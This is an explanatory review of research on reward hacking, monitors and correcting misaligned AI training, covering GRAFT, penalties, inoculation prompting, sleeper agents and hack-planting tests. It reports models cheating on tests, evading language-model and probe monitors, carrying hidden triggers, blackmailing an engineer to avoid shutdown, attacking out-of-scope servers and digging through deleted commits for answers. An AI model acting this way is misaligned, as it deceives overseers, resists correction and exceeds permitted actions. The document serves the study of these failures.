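| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |

Without the penalty, the model often used both "actually" and "indeed", but with it, the model consistently used "indeed". A person might infer from the three forbidden words that the designers wanted a plain answer, but the training gave the model no reason to, because "indeed" still earned more reward than a plain answer. Armstrong's hope requires that learning not to say "actually" also makes the model less likely to say "indeed", by enough to outweigh the extra 0.1.

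### Putting the misbehaviour in parts that can be deleted

Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor without letting it change the reward. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), builds on Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, who controlled which parts of a network learn from which data. A *gradient* gives the direction and size of the change that training makes to each parameter. GRAFT sends the gradients from flagged attempts to a part of the network that the developers later delete. It works as follows:

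1. The developers freeze the original model and add two small groups of new neurons to every layer, called the *retain adapter* and the *forget adapter*. In Qwen3-8B, the two together add about 0.7% to the number of parameters.
2. The model attempts the puzzles with both adapters switched on. It gets the ordinary, flawed reward, and the monitor flags some attempts.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, with double strength.
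4. At the same time, the model practises on separate *anchor* tasks with only the retain adapter switched on. In the Countdown experiment these were programming problems that offered no way to cheat.
5. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

In symbols, if g(·) is the gradient from a set of attempts, the two updates are, apart from scaling:

retain update = g(unflagged) + g(anchor)

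forget update = g(unflagged) + 2 × g(flagged)

A flagged attempt changes only one of the two adapters, so without the doubling it would have half the effect on the model. Training would then reinforce detected hacks less than undetected ones, and the monitor would act as a penalty.

The scoring of attempts also needs a small change. The training algorithm has the model attempt each puzzle several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose a flagged hack and an honest solution each earn 1, and two failures each earn 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the honest solution gets a score of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 and each failure gets −1. The retain adapter doesn't learn from the flagged hack, so its scores would add up to −1, and Ward and colleagues found that a negative total made the final model less stable. They therefore leave flagged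 attempts out of the average, which becomes 1/3. With the standard deviation still at 0.5, the honest solution gets about 1.33 and each failure about −0.67, so the scores add up to zero.

In the Countdown experiment, the model with both adapters used trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, it cheated in only 1.6%, less than before training. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model on a version where cheating was impossible. The alternatives they tested did worse on at least one of these measures:

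| Method | What it does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | Trains on the flawed reward | Cheats in most attempts; two of three runs collapsed |
| Reward penalty | Subtracts reward from flagged attempts | Cheats in about 26% of attempts |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction that allows or requests cheating, then removes it after training | Cheats less, but still cheats; solves fewer puzzles than GRAFT |
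| Preventative steering | Pushes the model's internal activations towards cheating in training, then stops | Cheats less, but still cheats; solves fewer puzzles than GRAFT |
| Anchor tasks only | Trains only on the programming problems | Doesn't learn to cheat, but improves only slightly at the puzzles |
| GRAFT without routing | Updates both adapters on every attempt, then deletes one | Solves as many puzzles as GRAFT but cheats in about 22% of attempts |

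The penalty and GRAFT used the same monitor, so their results differed because of how each method used it. Under GRAFT, a trivial test still earned the full reward, so a model that had learned to use one gained nothing by switching to constraint removal. The undetected hacks never became common enough for the retain adapter to learn much from them.

This can't be the whole explanation, because in some of the smaller tasks the model produced undetected hacks throughout training, yet the final model hardly used them. Ward and colleagues suggest that if the forget adapter already makes hacking likely, another hack doesn't change the retain adapter much, which would be a useful form of gradient starvation. They also suggest that undetected hacks may mainly strengthen features already in the forget adapter. They say their evidence for both explanations is limited.

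### Does the deleted part contain cheating in general?

Deleting the forget adapter would do little about other hacks if it had learned only to write trivial tests, so Ward and colleagues tested the Countdown-trained model on two sets of programming problems that it could also cheat on. On one set, from the website LeetCode, the starting model cheated in 11.5% of attempts and the model with both adapters cheated in 39.6%. The model with both adapters mostly cheated by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into its program, which isn't possible in Countdown. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%.

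This is some evidence for the kind of generalization that Armstrong asked about, though the model had generalized the misbehaviour rather than a rule against it. The generalization was also fragile. In four of five versions of the prompt that differed more from the training format, the model with both adapters cheated about as often as the starting model, and deleting the forget adapter also reduced the model's success at the tasks by 3 to 7 points.

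The generalization failed in the six small tasks, including the question about the banana. In each one, the monitor missed some form of the hack, and both penalizing and discarding flagged answers left high rates of undetected hacking. GRAFT led to less hacking than either method, though it often did worse than the penalty on the real task. It also led to less hacking than the penalty when the researchers made the monitor miss 50%, 75% or 90% of the hacks it could normally detect.

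In one of the six tasks, adding numbers, the extra words again earn a bonus. GRAFT worked when the monitor detected "indeed" and missed answers that used only the other three words. When Ward and colleagues swapped the two sets, so that the monitor missed "indeed", the GRAFT-trained model hacked at a rate of about 60%. GRAFT still worked after the same kind of swap in two other tasks, which they attribute to the monitor still detecting a substantial share of the hacks there.

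That explanation would be more useful if developers could tell in advance how large a share is enough. At the start of training on the addition task, the model hacked in about 15% of its answers, and only about 3% would have been hacks without "indeed", so the swap left the monitor with few hacks to detect. But GRAFT worked in the banana task, where four fifths of the initial hacks also went undetected. Developers could measure that share only if they already knew about the undetected hacks.

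GRAFT can also fail because it leaves the flawed reward in place. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model couldn't distinguish which prompts rewarded copying the list unsorted, and it learned to copy every time. It then produced no sorted lists for training to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worth trying on more prompts.

### Larger models and ordinary monitors

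Ward and colleagues designed the blind spots in these tasks and chose tasks in which penalties fail. They don't measure how often penalties fail in practice. Their reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters that gave a single answer to each prompt instead of acting over many steps as agents do.

They also tested a version of GRAFT on a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, that learned by imitating recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts cheated, and the researchers flagged a random fifth of those. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The GRAFT-trained model never cheated. The untrained model cheated in about 30% of tasks, as did a model trained only on the attempts that didn't cheat. Without that prompt, most of the models cheated in fewer than 5% of tasks, and the model trained with GRAFT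 without routing solved more tasks than the one trained with GRAFT. The researchers trained only one model per method, and random labels are easier to learn from than those of a monitor that consistently misses a certain kind of cheating.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties with more realistic monitors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could replace the function that runs the tests. One monitor was a language model that read the answers, and another was a *probe*, a small classifier that checks the model's internal activations for signs of cheating. Neither monitor had deliberately planted blind spots, but most of the ten runs with each still ended in reward hacking.

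Both monitors had been accurate when the researchers tested them before training. The researchers also simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These did at least as well as the realistic monitors at preventing hacking and improving the model's programming. The model can learn to exploit consistent mistakes but not random ones. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned less reward on average (0.8) than an honest attempt (about 1.25).

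The model adapted differently to each realistic monitor. Hacks that the language model missed were more likely to come with reassuring explanations, which became more common during training. With the probe, the model first produced hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Later the model's activations changed so that the probe also missed hacks it would have detected before. A probe trained on examples of this particular hack suppressed the hacking, but the activations still shifted in runs that hadn't supplied the probe's training examples.

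Wong and colleagues also found that adding easier problems reduced hacking, with or without a monitor. In the Countdown arithmetic, adding them corresponds to raising the 0.6 that an honest attempt earns. This helps against hacks that nobody has detected.

All of these methods depend on someone recognizing at least one form of the misbehaviour. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to reduce that need by starting one adapter with a bias towards cheating, taken from made-up pairs of examples. The bias is meant to make the gradients from real hacks collect in that adapter without labels. This suppressed about 63% of the hacking, while methods with labelled examples suppress nearly all of it. According to the post's full title, the approach doesn't work in realistic cases. Someone also still has to know enough about cheating to write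 the pairs.

### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

The reward was wrong in all of these experiments, but it was correct in CoinRun. As long as the coin is always at the end of the level, a monitor that reads the agent's behaviour has nothing to flag, so GRAFT has nothing to send to the forget adapter.

Once training includes levels with the coin elsewhere, the correct reward penalizes every way of missing the coin, so there is no equivalent of the word "indeed" in the Countdown experiment. The failure of penalties in that experiment is therefore no reason to expect that adding such levels will fail.

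The results do apply to agents whose work is too hard to score directly. Suppose the designers of an agent that handles email can't write a reward for "did what the user wanted", and rely on a monitor to flag signs that the agent is pursuing something else. The monitor's verdicts are then part of the reward, and the agent can learn any consistent mistake in them. GRAFT might help there, and Cloud and colleagues list reliable generalization of goals among the properties that depend on a network's internal mechanisms. But the Countdown model had learned to cheat in a way the monitor could label in individual attempts. A proxy goal may produce nothing a monitor could label until the agent meets a situation where the proxy and the intended goal diverge.

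## Where agents differ from classifiers

Shortcuts and proxy goals can both stay hidden until conditions change, so finding them is a similar problem. Correcting a proxy goal is harder than correcting a shortcut, because an agent takes many steps towards a goal and can change course on the way, while a classifier gives one answer per image. But many agents now run on language models, so developers can describe the flaw to them in words.

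### Finding another way to the same end

When a repaired classifier switches from relying on the background to relying on the object beside the car, training causes the switch. Once training ends, the network has no second method to use on a difficult picture.

An agent can switch methods in the middle of a task. Khalifa and colleagues saw this in o4-mini, the OpenAI model whose puzzle solutions their smaller models imitated. It usually solved the puzzles honestly, but when it couldn't find a solution it occasionally, without being asked, changed the checking code or made the check always return "True". If developers blocked that hack, the model could try another way to pass the test without any further training. When Ward and colleagues penalized one hack during training, their model ended up using another in about 26% of attempts.

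Which hack a model uses also depends on its training history. Khalifa and colleagues compared a model that had first imitated o4-mini's solutions with a smaller one that had only had reinforcement learning. The first cheated almost exclusively by disabling the test. The second never touched the test but changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. A patch based on only one model's behavior would have missed the other's method.

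An agent's general ability also matters, because harm that requires skill becomes possible only once the agent has that skill. A CoinRun agent that can't get past the obstacles never reaches the end wall, so its proxy goal makes little difference. Further training on ordinary levels would make it better at getting past the obstacles without teaching it to pursue the coin.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mentions two recent incidents in which skilled agents broke rules they knew. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One of Anthropic's Claude models kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated.

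### Good behaviour only where the training was

Engineers using Class Artifact Compensation can add an artifact to pictures of every class, but an agent faces too many kinds of situations for developers to cover them all in the same way. They correct the agent in the situations they can set up, and it may learn to behave well only there. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on the internal workings of models, reports the argument that safety training often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses a behaviour without removing the underlying ability.

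*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this. The researchers trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the input, then applied standard safety training, including imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the triggered behaviour could survive all three under some conditions. Because the *Sleeper Agents* researchers planted the behaviour, the result concerns how hard such behaviour is to remove and doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

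Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can acquire triggers that nobody planted. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model seemed fine on general questions. None of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The mention of fishing works much like the watermark on the cartons, since the model learned to associate it with a certain kind of answer.

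Later training on good examples reduced the problem but did not quite remove it. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then passed the standard tests almost perfectly. But when a prompt asked for answers in a format resembling code, about 0.4% were misaligned, several times the rate without that cue. An unmodified model's rate was zero.

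Mixing the good and bad examples in a single training set hid much more of the misalignment. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 25% of the time with the code-like format. Developers who didn't know what was in the bad data probably wouldn't think to test that format.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) examined a more realistic case, using reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research. The researchers then gave these models safety training based on human feedback, using chat-style prompts. According to Dubiński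 and colleagues, misbehaviour fell to zero on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some *agentic* tests, where the model acts through tools over several steps.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They attribute the behaviour mostly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Adding descriptions of tools to those chats substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. This resembles augmentation for classifiers, because once tools appear in some of the safety training, their presence no longer separates the situations where the model learned to be careful from the rest.

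### Corrections that spread

Removing a classifier's reliance on watermarks does not stop it from using source tags to recognise horses, because the two shortcuts are unconnected. In a language model, a single tendency can cause many behaviours, so correcting one behaviour may also change others that were not included in the training.

Khalifa and colleagues found that both cheating and its correction spread this way. They tested models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 3% to 38% after training on the number puzzles. The models couldn't reuse the trick from the puzzles, so they copied the expected answers into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. Penalizing cheating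 during the puzzle training reduced the share on HumanEval to 15% with the largest penalty, and on a second set of programming problems from 14% to 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of correcting the misbehaviour in the blackmail scenario and two similar ones, where an AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example answers.

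| Added training examples | Amount | Average misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, with answers that avoid the misconduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also discuss the ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

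The scenarios in the second row closely resemble the tests, and every example shows the right behaviour, yet they helped little. The advice in the last row is very different from the tests, because the user has the dilemma and the model only comments on it. Training on this advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about near-copies of the tests, and it did better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, misbehaviour was 19%.

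Training directly on test-like scenarios could also reduce the measured misbehaviour without improving the results of audits that used other situations, leaving developers without a warning sign while the underlying problem remained. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading companies' models a year after the blackmail findings, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

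How a correction spreads also depends on what the model learned before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were meant to follow. Two models given the same corrective training afterward could end up with different values if their documents had differed.

Principles learned this way don't necessarily survive a later reward for breaking them. Khursheed and colleagues trained the model gpt-oss-20b on a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, in three stages that used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning. They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On a set of impossible coding tasks, a version without the rules went from cheating on 3% to cheating on 38%, and the versions with the rules learned to cheat too. Continuing to reward the models for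 following the rules during this training didn't reduce the cheating. The models with the rules still cheated less on short writing tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks, but monitors caught fewer of their coding hacks.

### Giving permission to cheat

If a model's training examples contain a known flaw, developers can add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the flawed behaviour, as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) do in *Inoculation Prompting*. For examples of cheating in code, the instruction might ask for code that works only on the visible test. The examples stay the same, and the developers remove the instruction after training.

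This could work because training on an answer changes a model less when the model was already likely to produce it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a certain cheating answer after an ordinary prompt and a 90% chance after a prompt that asks for it. Under cross-entropy loss, if we treat the whole answer as a single choice, the correction is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to that answer. This factor is 0.99 after the ordinary prompt and 0.1 after the other. The smaller correction would also explain why instructions that drew out more bad behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four sets of experiments.

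One of these experiments has the same structure as the classifier problem. Wichers and colleagues trained a language model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using only reviews that mentioned ambiance and had a score of 3 or 4, or didn't mention it and had a lower score. The model did badly on test reviews with the opposite pattern. Adding an instruction to the training prompts to score reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance recovered most of the lost accuracy. Because the labels were correct and only the correlation was misleading, this experiment is closer to goal misgeneralization than the experiments with cheating are.

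It also shows that the method depends heavily on knowing the flaw. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food, did much worse, and vague instructions did worse than specific ones. In another experiment, meant to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction far less effective.

Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation prompting on the number puzzles. When instructed to exploit the loophole, the model cheated almost all the time in training, but it hardly cheated once they removed the instruction. However, its rate of honest solutions fell early in training and only partly recovered, whereas with penalties it kept improving. Prompts that forbade tampering with the test also reduced cheating but hurt skill more, and with the stricter one the model stopped solving puzzles altogether. In Ward and colleagues'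 version of the experiment, some cheating remained.

MacDiarmid and colleagues instead used inoculation to reduce the other misbehaviour that models learn when they are rewarded for cheating on coding tasks. They told the models during training that cheating on those tasks was acceptable. The models kept cheating, but their misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. The researchers propose that models learn from their original training text to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding cheating also encourages other bad behaviour. On this explanation, permission breaks the link because cheating with permission is little evidence of bad character. Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

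Attempts to reproduce this have had conflicting results. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, reported no measurable benefit in their open version of the experiment. One of them later agreed that misalignment had been too rare, and the error bars too wide, to support much of a conclusion.

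Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. It then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged, and rated its own cheating as more acceptable. After it learned to cheat, though, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. When documents tied cheating to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to cheat did acquire that trait. The researchers suspect that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, although they tested only one model and one set of tasks. Their result also means that asking a model about its principles is a poor way to check whether a correction has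 worked.

Inoculation can leave a trigger behind as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When they restored that prompt after training and asked about other topics, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned. The figure was 11.6% when the model had trained on wrong answers it wrote itself. Training on reasoning along with the answers also helped, reducing misalignment to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1. In some of their other experiments, prompts that resembled the original, or even gave the opposite instruction, also set off the behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats this as a risk in deployed models and tests a further stage of training that teaches the model to answer the same way with the inoculation prompt as without it.

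### Whether there is a goal to correct

The comparison with classifiers treats an agent's goal as something it learned, as a classifier learns a shortcut. Researchers disagree about whether today's systems have goals in that sense, and the answer affects what to expect from a repair.

One view is that the term "proxy goal" implies too much. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can guess an animal's drives fairly safely, since it has to eat and escape predators, but we don't know which drives a language model has, or if it has any. In ordinary conversation a model only produces text, so when it contradicts itself there may be no action to show which statement it believes. Khalifa and colleagues also argue that a loophole and enough training will produce reward hacking without any hidden agenda. Even the CoinRun agent had no single goal, since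 its actor and critic had learned different ones.

The case that agents have goals rests on how consistently they can behave across situations. Brown and Young's maze agents chose between objects so consistently that one score per object predicted most of their choices. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. A model that can look up and compare prices, but stops after three shops when asked for the cheapest of ten, would score low. Most models were not fully goal-directed by this measure, but each was fairly consistent from task to task, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. The measure covers goals stated in the prompt, whereas an agent learns a proxy goal in training.

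If a system's behaviour comes from one goal, a correction could spread widely, and so could the search for a substitute. If it comes from many habits tied to particular contexts, the system is more like a classifier with many shortcuts, and developers would have to correct it context by context. Evidence from language models is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that practice at giving advice changed how Claude Sonnet 4 acted when it faced a dilemma of its own, which is hard to explain as a habit tied to one context. But they also found that the same model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

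## Whether case-by-case patching can scale

Whether developers can keep up by correcting flaws one at a time depends on how many flaws there are, how quickly people or programs find them, how much work each repair takes, and how often a repair causes a new problem.

The rate of new problems determines whether the work ever ends. Suppose a system has F flaws, and each repair creates or exposes k new ones on average. Repairing the original flaws leaves kF new ones, repairing those leaves k²F, and so on. If k is below 1, the total number of repairs is

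F + kF + k²F + … = F / (1 − k)

If each repair creates k new flaws on average, fixing 100 flaws takes 125 repairs when k = 0.2 and 1,000 when k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the repairs never end. On the UrbanCars dataset, repairing one shortcut made the network rely more on the other, so k isn't zero for classifiers. For agents, the evidence is mostly developers' own accounts of how many rounds of repair they needed.

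### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Developers can't count undiscovered flaws, but the ones they have found offer some information about the rest. Suppose a monitor flags 200 transcripts (records of what an agent did), and people sort them by the kind of hack they show. Most kinds appear several times, but 12 appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next flagged transcript will show a new kind:

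N₁ / N = 12 / 200 = 6%

N is the number of flagged transcripts, here 200, and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear only once, here 12. If we remove one transcript at random, its kind will be missing from the other 199 only if it is one of those 12, which happens 6% of the time. The next flagged transcript should therefore be of a new kind with a probability of about N₁/N, or 6%.

The estimate doesn't give the number of undiscovered kinds. The 6% could come from one kind that makes up 6% of all hacks, or from 600 kinds that each make up 0.01%. Developers would soon find and fix the single kind, but fixing the 600 could take 600 repairs.

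If an exploit occurs in a share p of attempts, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 300 attempts without an exploit, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million attempts without an exploit.

A 1% bound still allows many exploits at the scale of current training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the company's language models, describes reinforcement learning in which each step uses 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. A 1% exploit rate would produce about 250 exploits per step. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would not appear in 300 tests 97% of the time, but it would occur two or three times per training step, and training would reinforce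 it.

### Where both estimates fail

Both calculations assume that the monitor catches every hack in the transcripts it checks. In the Countdown experiment of Ward and colleagues, every flagged transcript showed the same kind of hack, replacing the test, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of a new kind would have been zero. After the penalty stopped that hack, 300 transcripts with no flagged hacks would have put the rate of hacking below 1% by the rule of three, but the model was cheating in about 26% of attempts.

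If testers know that their monitor catches a share r of hacks, they can correct the upper bound on the hack rate to 3/(rn) after n attempts with no detected hacks. With r = 0.5, 300 such attempts bound the rate at about 2%. But r is an average, so a monitor that catches half of all hacks may catch every hack of one kind and none of another.

The calculations also assume that future attempts will resemble the tested ones. This assumption fails if the agent searches harder for exploits than the testers did. It also fails during training, because a hack that earns reward becomes more common. A test that finds no exploits therefore describes the agent only at the time of testing and on the tasks the testers chose.

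### Planting flaws to test the monitor

Developers can measure what a monitor misses by planting hacks themselves. If it catches 40 of 50 planted hacks, it catches about 80%. If it also flags 80 hacks that nobody planted, the true number of unplanted hacks is probably about 100, provided they are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built such opportunities into 21 text-based games. They gave the agent a mock file system and planted four kinds of hack in it:

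- a hidden file containing the solution
- a bug in the game's source code that the agent can exploit
- in two-player games, a file that reveals the opponent's instructions
- also in two-player games, a file whose contents the game inserts into the opponent's input

A program flags any use of these hacks without a human or language model judging the transcript, because the designers know where they put each one.

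Roth and colleagues used the games to compare agents instead of monitors. Twelve models used a planted hack in an average of 17.2% of trials, each made up of three games in a row. The rates varied greatly by kind of hack. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the planted bugs in 28% of trials. GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% of trials and read the opponent's instructions in 60%. Avoiding one kind of hack is therefore poor evidence that a model will avoid another.

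Their other experiments show how much the hacking rate depends on the test conditions. Most models hacked more as the games got harder. When models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often played several before their first hack, then almost always hacked again. A model might therefore not hack in three hundred separate short games but still hack in a long session. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but didn't eliminate them.

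EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a more direct test of monitors. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, partly to find out whether models that learn to hack can be monitored robustly. The researchers had more trouble than expected getting models to hack through reinforcement learning, which they suspect is because the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily generalize hacking from one problem to another.

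Planted hacks can only be ones that somebody thought of. A monitor might detect all 26 types and still miss a 27th.

### Attacking an environment until nothing works

To keep an agent from finding exploits that testers missed, developers can use another agent as the tester, as Xiaomi did for its coding tasks. Many of these tasks ask the agent to fix a bug in public software that the project's programmers have already fixed. Xiaomi's model had learned to look for the existing fix, for example by installing a newer release and reading its source code, or by downloading the corrected file.

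Xiaomi first removed anything that might reveal the answer, including build logs, leftover patches, cached copies and the project's later history, and cut off network access. It then had a *hack agent* attack each environment, guided by earlier exploits. The agent found many routes that Xiaomi had not seen in training and that the cleanup had missed. Xiaomi closed them and reran the agent, which repeatedly found more, until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

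Xiaomi kept looking for hacks during training. It audited transcripts, and a grading model set the reward to zero for any attempt it confirmed as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts.

The rounds ended, so k was below 1 for this searcher. But a stronger searcher might have found more, and the agent in training was getting stronger. A rate just under 2% would still mean almost 500 confirmed hacks in each training step. If 6% were of new kinds, as in the Good–Turing example, developers would have about 30 to investigate per step. The 2% is the company's own figure and leaves out any hacks the grader didn't recognize.

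The cost seems manageable for a large company. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, and 12.7% of the computation went to grading. That share comes to about $330,000, which also covers judging the quality of solutions.

Leaving leaks open can also distort training. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models on a mixture of coding and office tasks. In one early run, the model copied existing code in 12.33% of its attempts at one kind of programming task. Those attempts made up 42.84% of the rewarded attempts, which means that much of what training reinforced was copying. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from tampering.

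For the office tasks, they needed three repairs to fix a single flaw. A language model helped to grade these tasks and was too lenient about malformed tool calls (commands the system couldn't read). One attempt got full marks even though the system had rejected 90 of them. By step 97 of training, the reward had collapsed. Each time the problem appeared, the researchers went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the rules:

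| Problem at step | Restarted from step | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97 | 70 | Subtract 0.1 from the reward for each malformed call |
| 146 | 130 | Halve the response limit and cut the maximum number of turns from 150 to 50 |
| 187 | 170 | End the attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call |

After the third repair, training stayed stable until at least step 270. The researchers learned that a repair was insufficient only when the reward collapsed again, so the restarts discarded about 60 steps of training.

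### Agents that keep looking for the answer

Closing a leak stops an agent from finding the answer, but the agent may still look for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested eight coding models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, on 20 tasks from three large software projects. Each model tried each task three times in an environment with no network access, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code from each project's history.

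Nearly every model tried to recover the answer anyway. They typically worked on the problem first and searched when they got stuck. Some looked for later commits (saved versions of the code) in the project's history, then for deleted commits in its storage, and finally for a newer copy of the code anywhere on the disk. One DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the files. When every search failed, it went back to the problem. The only two tasks where no model tried to recover the answer were among the easiest, such as correcting an email address in a copyright notice.

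Gui interprets the searching as a shortcut the models learned in training environments that leaked answers. If so, it closely resembles the watermark shortcut, since the behaviour persists after the feature that rewarded it is gone. But Gui didn't examine the models' training, and programmers also look for existing fixes when they are stuck. Some of the commands Gui counts, such as listing installed libraries, can be ordinary engineering, though the repeated searches through deleted commits are harder to explain that way.

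Gui counted none of Claude Opus 4.8's 60 runs as cheating. By the rule of three, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 5%, or higher if runs on the same task tend to go the same way. The result also applies only to the conditions Gui tested. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had another model audit 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on a public benchmark, and found cases where Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known answer. Scores fell when Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web. Its own model, Composer 2.5, dropped from 74.7% to 54.0%, though some of that drop may reflect the loss of legitimate help from the web.

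Agents also sometimes work around the patches. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case in which the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions and the agents tried other commands instead. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of software tasks, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric.

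Gui's survey of other audits includes a post by the evaluation company Vals AI titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". That claim conflicts with Xiaomi's account that its hack agent found nothing more to exploit, unless the two refer to different sets of tasks.

### Automating the repairs

AI systems can now do some of the work of repairing flaws as well as finding them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a larger test of automated repair.

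In one study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 acted as automated researchers and tried to correct ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent repeatedly read about earlier methods, proposed a new one, trained the model for about 30 minutes and got a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks, each measuring how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. For example, a method that raised a benchmark result from 0.5 to 0.8 out of 1 closed 60% of the gap. The score was the geometric mean of these measurements, so a method scored zero if it left any one benchmark unimproved.

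All ten failures became less common. The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. Inference cost about $4 an hour per agent, so a full run with five agents cost at most about $960, excluding the training hardware. This is less than the $1,200 cost of eight hours of a human researcher's time at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

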